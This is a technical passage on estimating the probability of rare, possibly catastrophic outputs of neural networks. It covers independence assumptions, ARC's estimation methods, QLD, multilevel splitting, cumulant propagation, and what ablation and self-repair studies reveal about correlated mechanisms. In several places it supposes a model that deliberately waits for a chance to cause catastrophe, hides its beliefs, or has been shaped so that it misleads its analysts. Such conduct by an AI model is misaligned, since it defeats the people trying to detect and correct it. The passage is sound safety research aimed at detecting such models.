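Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to programs that process the same inputs, some of which cause more trouble than others, even if the programs share no code, faults or authors. The mechanisms inside a neural network have much more in common, because they receive the same input through the same earlier layers and a single training process shaped them all using the same data. If programs written by students on opposite sides of the United States failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, there is at least as much reason to expect mechanisms in one network to be active together.

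This argument relies on an analogy, however, which is weakest when it comes to the purpose of each part. All 27 students were trying to compute the same thing, so an input that was hard for one was likely to be hard for others. Mechanisms in a network can have different functions, and an input that activates one may leave another inactive. This makes them more like programs written using Littlewood and Miller's different methods, whose covariance can be positive or negative.

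The difficulty function is also an average over many programs that developers could have written, whereas a trained network is a single fixed object. For two programs that already exist, Littlewood and colleagues arrive at the earlier formula for two correlated events, which adds a correlation term to the product of the events' probabilities. The formula also holds for any two mechanisms in a network, but it doesn't determine whether their correlation is positive or how large it is. Researchers have to measure the correlation in the network itself, on the inputs they care about, and can't substitute the factors found for programs.

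## Estimating rare outputs from a model's activations

Researchers can measure how often two mechanisms are active together only if they coincide often enough to show up in a sample. For rarer outputs, researchers have to extrapolate, and several methods do this by assuming that parts of a model's activations are independent. When researchers checked one of these methods against known probabilities, its estimates were mostly too high, whereas assuming independence had made estimates too low for backup generators, mortgage securities and student programs.

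### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the presumption of independence to estimate quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. It first assumes that the parts of a quantity are independent, then revises the estimate if it finds a reason why they are related.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives an example in which the first guess is terrible. In a Sudoku grid, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. If someone fills the 81 squares at random, any given row, column or box is right with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,070. Treating all 27 requirements as independent gives

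9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 3 × 10^-5

valid grids, when there are actually about 7 × 10^21. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10^26, because meeting some of the requirements makes it easier to meet the others. Once all the rows and eight of the columns are right, for example, the last column has to be right too, but the product still includes a factor of 1 in 1,070 for it. Wu improves the estimate by counting the ways to fill the boxes exactly and presuming independence only for the rows and columns. That gives about 15,000 grids, which is still too low by a factor of more than 10^17.

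The direction of the error depends on how the parts are related. Take the formula (A or B) and (A or C), where A, B and C are each true with probability 1/2, independently. Each clause in brackets is true with probability 3/4, so multiplying gives 9/16. But both clauses are true whenever A is, and when A is false they are both true only if B and C are. The actual probability is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

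If we change the second clause to (not A or C), A can satisfy only one clause at a time. The actual probability drops to 1/2, so 9/16 is too high. These errors are small, but they can grow with more clauses. If a hundred clauses each contain A and a different second condition, the product is about 3 × 10^-13, while the actual probability is just over 1/2.

ARC points out that multiplying is exactly right on average for formulas chosen at random, but can be very wrong for a formula selected because it is often true. Neural networks have the same problem, because training selects a network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) for the behaviour they produce. ARC acknowledges that accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so no fast method can be accurate for every network unless P equals NP. It hopes only for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately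 cause a catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that when an estimate is far off, there is a reason that an analyst could include in the calculation. For example, a circuit that should output 1 on half of its inputs might do so on only 49%, perhaps because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. Even if the conjecture is true, someone still has to find the reason before relying on the estimate.

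### Modelling activations layer by layer

To apply the presumption to a neural network, researchers need a description of its activations. In one approach, ARC treats the model and the catastrophe detector as a single network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Researchers start with a probability distribution over inputs and use it to approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations. They then use that distribution to approximate the second layer's, and so on through the final layer. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to an output of 1.

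Each distribution has to be simple enough to calculate with. Researchers could use a Gaussian with the right averages and covariances, which includes pairwise correlations but, like the Gaussian copula, has no tail dependence. They could also describe each layer as a sum of features whose strengths vary independently, as in ARC's example of twenty features. ARC notes that this second method is limited because it searches for features that describe typical activations well, and a "lethality" feature might be almost useless for that even if it matters a great deal for catastrophes.

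A more basic problem is that the method keeps no record of how each layer computed its results. Suppose h is a function that gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no simple pattern. A network's first layer takes an input x and passes on both x and y = h(x). Its second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The network compares h(x) with itself, so it always outputs 1.

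A layered estimate gets this wrong. The relationship between x and y is too complicated for the first layer's distribution to capture, so the analyst has to treat y as a coin toss unrelated to x. The second layer recomputes h(x), which looks like another coin toss. Two independent tosses match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

A factor-of-two error may not matter, but such errors multiply. If a harmful output required thirty matches of this kind, each with a different function, the layered estimate would be 2^-30, or about 1 in a billion, for an output that occurs every time. The estimate can also be too high. If the network output 1 only when the two values differed, it would never output 1, but the layered estimate would still be 0.5.

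ARC proposes recognizing that both layers compute the same thing and counting it as a single coin toss. This requires one description of all the layers together. If the description allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail checks it always passes. If it allows only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate has to be zero unless the analyst can tell that a catastrophic input exists, and working that out may be too hard computationally. ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed for these reasons, and uses it mainly because it is easy to explain.

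### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton tried something simpler in real language models. They described only the last activation before the output, and measured it instead of deriving it from earlier layers. They also chose a simple kind of rare output, in which the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, the target. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has five steps:

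1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each one, record the activation just before the model turns it into a score, or logit, for every token. In the models they tested, this activation is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Whiten the activations, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened activation that gives the target the highest score, and note its direction. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation to produce the target.
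4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along this direction and a part b that contains everything else. Across the sample, a and b are uncorrelated.
5. Combine every a with every b, including parts that came from different inputs. This makes n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of them that produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, the last step gives about 4.3 billion combinations. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so a computer can sort the values of a and count how many fall in that interval instead of checking every combination.

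Wu and Hilton use Gaussian examples to show how much this can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a and b are independent, and the target appears when their sum is high enough. For a target with a probability of 10^-9, QLD needs about 32,000 samples to detect it reliably. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000. If only a matters, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs a billion samples, the same as ordinary sampling.

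Recombination gives the right answer on average only if a and b are independent, which whitening doesn't guarantee. If a large a usually comes with an unusual b, the artificial activations will pair them too rarely.

### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, and random English or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. In each case, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) model calls, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced a target.

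The paper compares QLD with two forms of importance sampling. One adjusts the odds of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. The paper also tests a simpler method, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The baseline is the best single probability estimate for all the target tokens.

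If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss across the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
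| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

QLD performed worse than both kinds of importance sampling, and its advantage over the single guess was smaller in the larger models. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples than its budget allowed, its performance improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that a poor independence assumption was limiting it, since enough samples would have removed any error from an uneven split between a and b.

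### Overestimates and underestimates

The ranking doesn't show whether QLD's estimates were too high or too low. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. The adjustment also removes much of any consistent overestimation or underestimation. Nobody could make the same adjustment for a real catastrophe, because its true probability would be unknown.

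In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a comparison of unadjusted estimates on the same models and input distributions, after fixing a bug in QLD. QLD mostly overestimated, and its overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. This could happen if a and b work against each other at the extremes. For example, inputs that push the activation strongly towards the target might also raise the score of a rival token, so the target seldom wins. QLD would combine that strong push with the b of another input on which the rival was weak.

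Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of multilevel splitting, which multiplies conditional probabilities step by step. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how far the target is ahead of or behind its closest rival. Each step keeps the highest-scoring 40%, so reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 steps.

Parulekar and Liu use a fitted description of typical activations to guide how the copies vary. In this description, each whitened coordinate has its own Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Their method therefore also assumes independence, but between coordinates, and only in this description.

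They scored the estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and which they can adjust to penalise underestimates more or less heavily. In its symmetric form, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction has a loss of about

2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

The stricter form in the table is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's loss.

| Model | QLD, symmetric | Splitting, symmetric | QLD, strict on underestimates | Splitting, strict on underestimates |
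|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD would have a symmetric loss of 67 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 1,300, and a loss of 17 corresponds to a factor of about 110. Splitting has a lower symmetric loss than QLD but takes 300 to 400 times as long per token. QLD does better on the stricter loss because that loss penalizes overestimates only slightly. Both forms of importance sampling had symmetric losses above 200 on every model, because they often failed to find a triggering input and returned zero.

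QLD's estimates still aren't a safe upper limit. The true probabilities were at least 10^-9 and no probability exceeds 1, so an overestimate can't score more than about 20 on the stricter loss. QLD's average loss was above 20 in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, which means some of its estimates must have been far too low. The average for splitting was above 20 in 20 of the 24 combinations.

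Parulekar and Liu investigated the worst underestimates from splitting, which were most common for hexadecimal strings. The random variation of the copies seemed to be working properly, so they suspected the description of the activations. They took 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model and counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With a Gaussian for each coordinate, 92% were. With Student-t distributions, the share fell to 50% for 10 degrees of freedom, 8% for 5 and zero for 3. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean that extreme values are more common.)

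They also tried a joint Student-t distribution, in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme at the same time. At 5 degrees of freedom, this reduced the share from 8% to zero. They take this as a sign that assuming independent coordinates causes some of the underestimates, but 8% of 12 targets is a single token. The evidence that each coordinate needs a heavier tail is much stronger, because switching each one from a Gaussian to a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom fixed the underestimates for ten of the 12 targets.

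Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on the same token, the estimates typically agreed to within about 25%. The size of the error varied far more between tokens. For splitting, the standard deviation across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and inputs.

The comparison is also uncertain because a token with a probability of 10^-9 appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD on the symmetric loss, but it stayed ahead when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

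Researchers therefore have to test a method to learn whether it overestimates or underestimates. One method assumed independence between two parts of an activation and mostly overestimated, while another assumed it between coordinates and sometimes underestimated severely. Researchers can run these tests on outputs whose probabilities they know, but those outputs have to be common enough to count, and the method may behave differently on rarer ones.

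These results also don't carry over directly to real text. In both studies, the experimenters drew each input token independently, so any dependence between activations came from the model's own computation. In real text, a single fact can affect many words at once. For example, the year an article was written, such as 2032, affects which president it mentions and many of its other details. The experiments exclude this dependence, so QLD's overestimates are no reason to expect overestimates in deployment.

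### Cumulant propagation

Instead of assuming independence and hoping that the error is small, researchers can add corrections for dependence one at a time. In May 2026, ARC researchers reported results for a method that does this, called cumulant propagation, in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu worked on QLD and the Sudoku example.)

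Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. A first-order cumulant is an average, and a second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. Higher orders describe relationships among three or more quantities that the lower orders don't capture, and they are zero for a Gaussian distribution. If we write κ for a cumulant and again score events as 1 or 0, then

P(A and B) = P(A) P(B) + κ(A, B)

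and, for three events with probabilities a, b and c,

P(A and B and C) = abc + a κ(B, C) + b κ(A, C) + c κ(A, B) + κ(A, B, C).

Multiplying the marginal probabilities keeps only the first term of the cumulant expansion. In the running example, where a hidden condition present in 1 input in 10,000 tends to activate all three mechanisms, that term is 10^-9 and the three pairwise corrections add 2.4 × 10^-7. The third-order cumulant accounts for nearly all of the true probability, 7.3 × 10^-5, so stopping at the pairwise corrections would give an estimate about 300 times too low.

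Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. An MLP is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The method starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, up to a chosen order, without running the network on any input.

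This works because a wide network with random weights produces activations that are close to Gaussian, with deviations that low-order cumulants can describe. The average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width and K is the highest cumulant order the method tracks. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It does worse in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when Wu and colleagues tracked fourth-order cumulants.

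They also tested it on rare events by having the network output whether its final value exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than that.

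Trained networks are harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order deviations much more important, so the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC has also studied two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, and it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. The running example has the same difficulty on a small scale, since nearly all of the probability is in the highest-order term.

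The researchers hope to get the missing information by recording each new piece of structure as it forms during training, but they don't yet have a method for this. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher speaking for himself writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The May 2026 results are strong evidence that analysts can estimate the probability of rare events in random networks without sampling. But random networks haven't been through the selection that makes the presumption of independence risky in a trained model.

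### Correlations in the world

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, argues in his series *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* that even a perfect understanding of the model may not be enough. Suppose researchers discover that a model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. They can afford to check 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in only two of them. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is

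(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10^-12.

At 2.5 billion messages a day, this would mean about one catastrophe every 50 days. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, there would be 500,000 catastrophes a day. Matolcsi argues that this correlation depends on what people write, so researchers may not be able to find it by studying the model.

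According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect the information in the model's weights, and that nobody can hope to do better than that. If the weights contain information about a link between unkindness and untruth, ARC's methods should find it. Otherwise, the researchers don't need to know about the link.

This standard makes most sense for a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, because it needs some idea of when one will come. Matolcsi considers the position reasonable, but says it gives up on predicting accidental misbehaviour, since a model usually has no information about how often its users will trigger it. After a year of trying, he also still can't explain what it means for an estimate to match what the model knows. If it means matching the model's own prediction of when it will act, he thinks researchers would have to extract a belief that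 the model may be hiding, a problem ARC had already been working on for years.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View*, which came later and is not a direct reply, suggests treating the model and the world differently. Researchers should not assume that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated in a sample, because training has shaped the model, possibly to mislead them. Nobody has shaped the world that way, so they can learn about the model's inputs from samples. For instance, they can only find out how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice by measuring it. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

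Learning the input distribution from samples would account for common correlations but might miss those that matter for rare events. Suppose that a tenth of the extremely unkind prompts in Matolcsi's example also had the other two properties. The true probability would be 2 × 10^-5, or 2.5 million times the product, yet a sample of 10,000 prompts would have an 82% chance of containing none with all three properties. Some people also design inputs to mislead a model, and the assumption that inputs aren't adversarial fails in those cases.

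Matolcsi is more hopeful about using these estimates in training, where the aim is to lower the estimate and its exact value matters less. He warns, however, that the estimate would have to be very reliable, or training could lower it without making the model safer. This could happen in the hidden-condition example if training eliminated every activation of the three mechanisms except those under the hidden condition. Each mechanism would then be active on 9 inputs in 100,000 instead of 100, and the product of their probabilities would fall from 10^-9 to 7 × 10^-13, but all three would still be active together on 7.3 inputs in 100,000.

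## What ablation can show about independence

Researchers often call two parts of a model independent when removing one leaves the other working as before. They test this by ablation, removing or overwriting a mechanism's activation to see what changes. Multiplying marginal probabilities requires a different kind of independence, in which the mechanisms are active on the same inputs exactly as often as chance would produce. Either kind can hold without the other, so an ablation that finds no connection between two mechanisms doesn't justify multiplying their probabilities.

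### Effects and coincidences

Suppose that mechanisms A and B are each active on 1 input in 1,000, and that both read the same upstream feature, the hidden condition of the running example. Neither reads the other, so ablating A doesn't change B on any input. But both are active on about 82 inputs in a million, when independence would give one. Likewise, keeping one of the two commuters at home wouldn't get the other to work on time, because the railway delays them both.

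Ablation can also reveal a strong link between two mechanisms that are never active together. Suppose a trigger appears in 2 of every 1,000 inputs. Mechanism A responds to half of these and suppresses mechanism B on them, while B responds to the other half. Ablating A makes B active twice as often, even though the two are never active on the same input. Multiplying their probabilities gives 1 in a million, or 2,500 coincidences a day on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, when the true number is zero.

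The table compares five possible relationships. In every row, each mechanism is active on 1 input in 1,000.

| Relationship | What ablating A does to B | Inputs per million that activate both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B respond to unrelated features | Nothing | 1 |
| Both respond to the hidden condition | Nothing | 82 |
| A suppresses B | B is active more often | 0 |
| Only A activates B | B is never active | 1,000 |
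| A changes which feature B responds to, but not how often B is active | B is active on different inputs | 1 |

A researcher who only runs ablations cannot distinguish the first two rows. In the last row, ablation reveals a real effect, but multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) gives a formal definition that helps explain how mechanisms can be independent in one sense and dependent in the other. Two events are causally independent, relative to some part of a system, if fixing that part at any value makes their joint probability equal the product of their separate probabilities. The running example meets this definition when that part is the hidden condition, because the mechanisms are dependent only when inputs with and without the condition are mixed.

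Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, found something similar in real models. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. Xu grouped the heads of three language models by how often they focused strongly on the same inputs, then ablated one group at a time. In two of the models, this did more damage than ablating random groups of the same size. In the third, OLMoE, the heads showed a statistically clear pattern of joint activity, but ablating the group slightly improved the model's predictions. Xu points out that heads with a shared upstream driver may be active together without carrying out a function together, and concludes that joint activity can suggest a circuit but not confirm one.

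That rule is sensible for finding circuits, but applying it to probabilities would be a mistake. The heads in OLMoE were active together whether or not they did anything useful as a group, so multiplying their separate frequencies would still be wrong. Xu's results don't show how large the error would be for rare events, because Xu counted each head as active on the half of the inputs where its focus was strongest.

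### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers who ablate an activation have to replace it with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input, usually one chosen at random.

For a mechanism that is off on 999 inputs out of 1,000, all three have nearly the same effect, usually none. A test on 10,000 random inputs would include about ten that activate A. Even with the hidden condition, B would be active on fewer than one of those ten on average, so the test would provide almost no information about what happens when both are active.

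The choice matters more for components that always produce some output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows that ablating a head can change a model's output through LayerNorm, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total smaller, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left. For one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Resample ablation caused some amplification on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. An ablation can therefore alter the effect of components that have no other connection to the one it removes, which a researcher could mistake for a link between two mechanisms.

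Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablated model may have a combination of activations that no input could produce. The model never encountered such states in training, so its behaviour in them may reveal little about how it handles real inputs.

### Single and joint ablation

A single ablation removes one mechanism, and a joint ablation removes several at once. Let D(A) be the amount by which some output score falls when a researcher removes A. An additivity test checks whether

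D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B).

Two simple cases fail this test in opposite directions. If an output needs both A and B, removing either or both eliminates it, so all three ablations have an effect of 1 and the joint effect is half the sum of the single effects. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, removing just one has an effect of 0, while removing both has an effect of 1.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, with more than two mechanisms, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. Three mechanisms have four such terms, but twenty have far too many to measure one by one.

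These ablation tests do not show how often the mechanisms are active together. A score that simply adds the contributions of A and B passes the additivity test whether both are active on 1 input in a million or on 1,000 in a million. Conversely, two statistically independent mechanisms fail the test if the output needs both. In the running example, harm requires all three mechanisms, so ablating any one prevents it every time. This shows that all three are necessary, but not whether multiplying their probabilities gives the correct probability of harm.

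Additivity matters more when researchers add up separate routes to harm. If two mechanisms cause harm only in combination, ablating both together can reveal a route that researchers might miss, or attribute to one mechanism alone, if they ablated each separately.

Real networks often fail additivity tests. In a standard test case, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Researchers measure how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". Using sentences of this kind, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 attention heads in the known circuit reduced this margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 reduced it by 1.44. But ablating all 144 reduced it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The other heads increase the margin when the circuit is intact but decrease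 it when the circuit is ablated.

A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects can have more than one explanation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested 20 pairs of related features in a model of gene activity in cells. In every pair, ablating both features had less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But the joint effect would also be smaller than the sum if the two features formed a chain, with one depending on the other. Redundancy in which either feature is enough on its own gives a joint effect larger than the sum.

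### When either part is enough

If either of two active mechanisms is enough to cause harm, removing only one does not prevent the harm because the other still causes it. A researcher who ablated one mechanism at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would leave both off the list of routes to harm.

Researchers can find parts that are missed when they disrupt one component in a normal run by starting with a disrupted run and restoring one component at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that disruption finds every part of a serial circuit, where all the parts are necessary, but only the output of a parallel one, where any part is enough. Restoration finds every part of a parallel circuit but only the output of a serial one.

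In a well-known case in GPT-2 small, three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output, and earlier research identified eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

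An output that survives the ablation of A doesn't show whether A and B are normally active together. B may have been active all along, in which case the two mechanisms coincide and the product of their probabilities may be too low as an estimate of their joint probability. Or B may have become active only because A was missing, in which case they never coincide on real inputs and the product is too high. In the running example, suppose either mechanism were enough for harm. The harm would then survive the removal of A on about 8% of the inputs that activate A, because B is also active on those. If B were instead a backup that was dormant until A was removed, the harm would survive on all the inputs that activate A, although the two mechanisms were never active together.

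Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead compare the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether any similar damage would give the same result, they repeated the procedure with other trios of heads whose removal hurt the model about as much. The success rate fell to about 40%, which is no better than guessing.

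However, the heads called "backup" do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so these heads were already contributing. A fourth had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed. A fifth hurt the model's performance before the removal and helped it afterwards.

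Failing to find a backup is weak evidence that none exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search for a second circuit after ablating the first found no strong, compact replacement. But the paper notes that a backup could be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different inputs or a different measure of success.

### Self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2023. That year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a larger model and saw later layers make up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, and researchers now call it self-repair.

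Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens with individual heads and ordinary text. They used resample ablation on models from several families and measured each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

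They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. LayerNorm accounted for about 30% of the repair, a figure they treat as only a rough indication. They thought self-repair as a whole was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

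Another part of it came from neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head. Suppose an early component adds x to a score, and a later one reads that output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The later component has only stopped subtracting, although the small drop makes it look as if it had compensated for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda's definition of this kind of opposition requires a causal link between the two components, and a footnote excludes cases where a third component upstream drives both. That exclusion makes sense for a study of what ablation does, but the excluded case matters most for multiplying probabilities. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that name movers and their backups may respond to a shared signal that the text calls for a name. As evidence, they fed the backups the activations that the name movers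 normally read, and the backups started copying names too.

### A response that exists before the ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents evidence against the argument that, because later components change only when something is missing, self-repair is irrelevant to a model running normally.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation in steps towards the value it took on the partner statement:

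a(λ) = m − λΔ/2.

Here m is the midpoint between the original value and the partner's value, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original. The dose λ is 1 when the core is unchanged, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. To do this, they replaced its activation with the value it would have on the partner statement, computed with the same treatment of the core, and recorded how far the score for the correct verdict fell. A component that switched on only after a failure would contribute a constant amount at first and then more beyond some dose. A component with a permanent connection to the core would follow a straight line,

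E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the strength of the connection.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, meaning single neurons or other fixed patterns in the weights. For 68 of them, the slope γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights. These directions supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. The other 16 were relays, whose support weakened along with the core's. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted 65% to 91% of the variation at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model.

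A permanent connection can look like a dormant backup. If "own" is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.1 when the core's signal is absent, and 0.2 when the signal is reversed. An ordinary ablation tests only one dose, so a researcher would just see an inactive component become active. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and that five of those seven were backup heads.

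Their results also suggest that standard ablations are poorly controlled. Replacing the core's activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Mean ablation gave a dose near zero on average, but its size reached 5.1 on individual statements, far beyond the range in which the lines held. Resampling from similar statements often leaves the activation almost unchanged, because about half the replacements come from statements with the same answer, so a researcher who saw no effect might have removed very little.

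In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both neurons moved the later components more than changing either one alone. In Mistral, the joint response at lower doses was larger than the sum of the separate responses. In Gemma, it was slightly smaller than the sum. A full swap of both neurons gave 0.43, while swapping each one separately gave 0.34 and 0.13.

This experiment gives good evidence that the connection is permanent, but weaker evidence that the response to dose is exactly linear. The extra doses lay between those used for fitting, and a slight curve predicted their responses better than a straight line did. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, six narrowly missed the threshold. All 81 directions came from a list of those whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity,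 so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. The main experiment covers only one task and the single token that gives the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out other components that switch on only after an ablation.

If two components are connected in the intact model, they will usually vary together on ordinary inputs. Self-repair can therefore be a sign of statistical dependence, though not necessarily the dangerous kind. When harm depends on a total crossing a threshold, counterweights make extreme totals less likely, while relays make them more likely. Suppose one contribution has a standard deviation of 1 and another always cancels 70% of it. The total has a standard deviation of 0.3, but treating the two as independent would give 1.22. For a threshold at five times 1.22, the independence assumption would put the probability of a crossing at about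 3 in 10 million, but the threshold is actually 20 standard deviations away and practically unreachable. This calculation assumes that the cancellation continues at extreme values, which an experiment on ordinary statements can't establish.

### Directions that don't affect each other

Researchers sometimes use geometry as evidence that two parts of a model are separate. A concept may correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and removing one direction from an activation has no immediate effect on another at right angles to it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this separation lasts through the rest of the network. When they ablated either of two directions at right angles, both related to how a model refuses harmful requests, the other became weaker in later layers. The layers in between are non-linear,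 so they can mix directions that were separate.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet this standard if ablating either one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the model's activations at any layer examined. They measure this strength by cosine similarity, which is 1 when an activation points along a direction and 0 when it is at right angles to it. They added this requirement to their search and found several directions that barely affected one another.

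Representational independence still describes only the effects of ablation. The test compares the same prompts with and without an ablation, so two directions can pass even if they are always strong on the same prompts. That seems likely here, because every direction Wollschläger and colleagues found is related to refusal, and models refuse harmful requests. The researchers also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the underlying mechanisms could be.

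### A test that bears on multiplication

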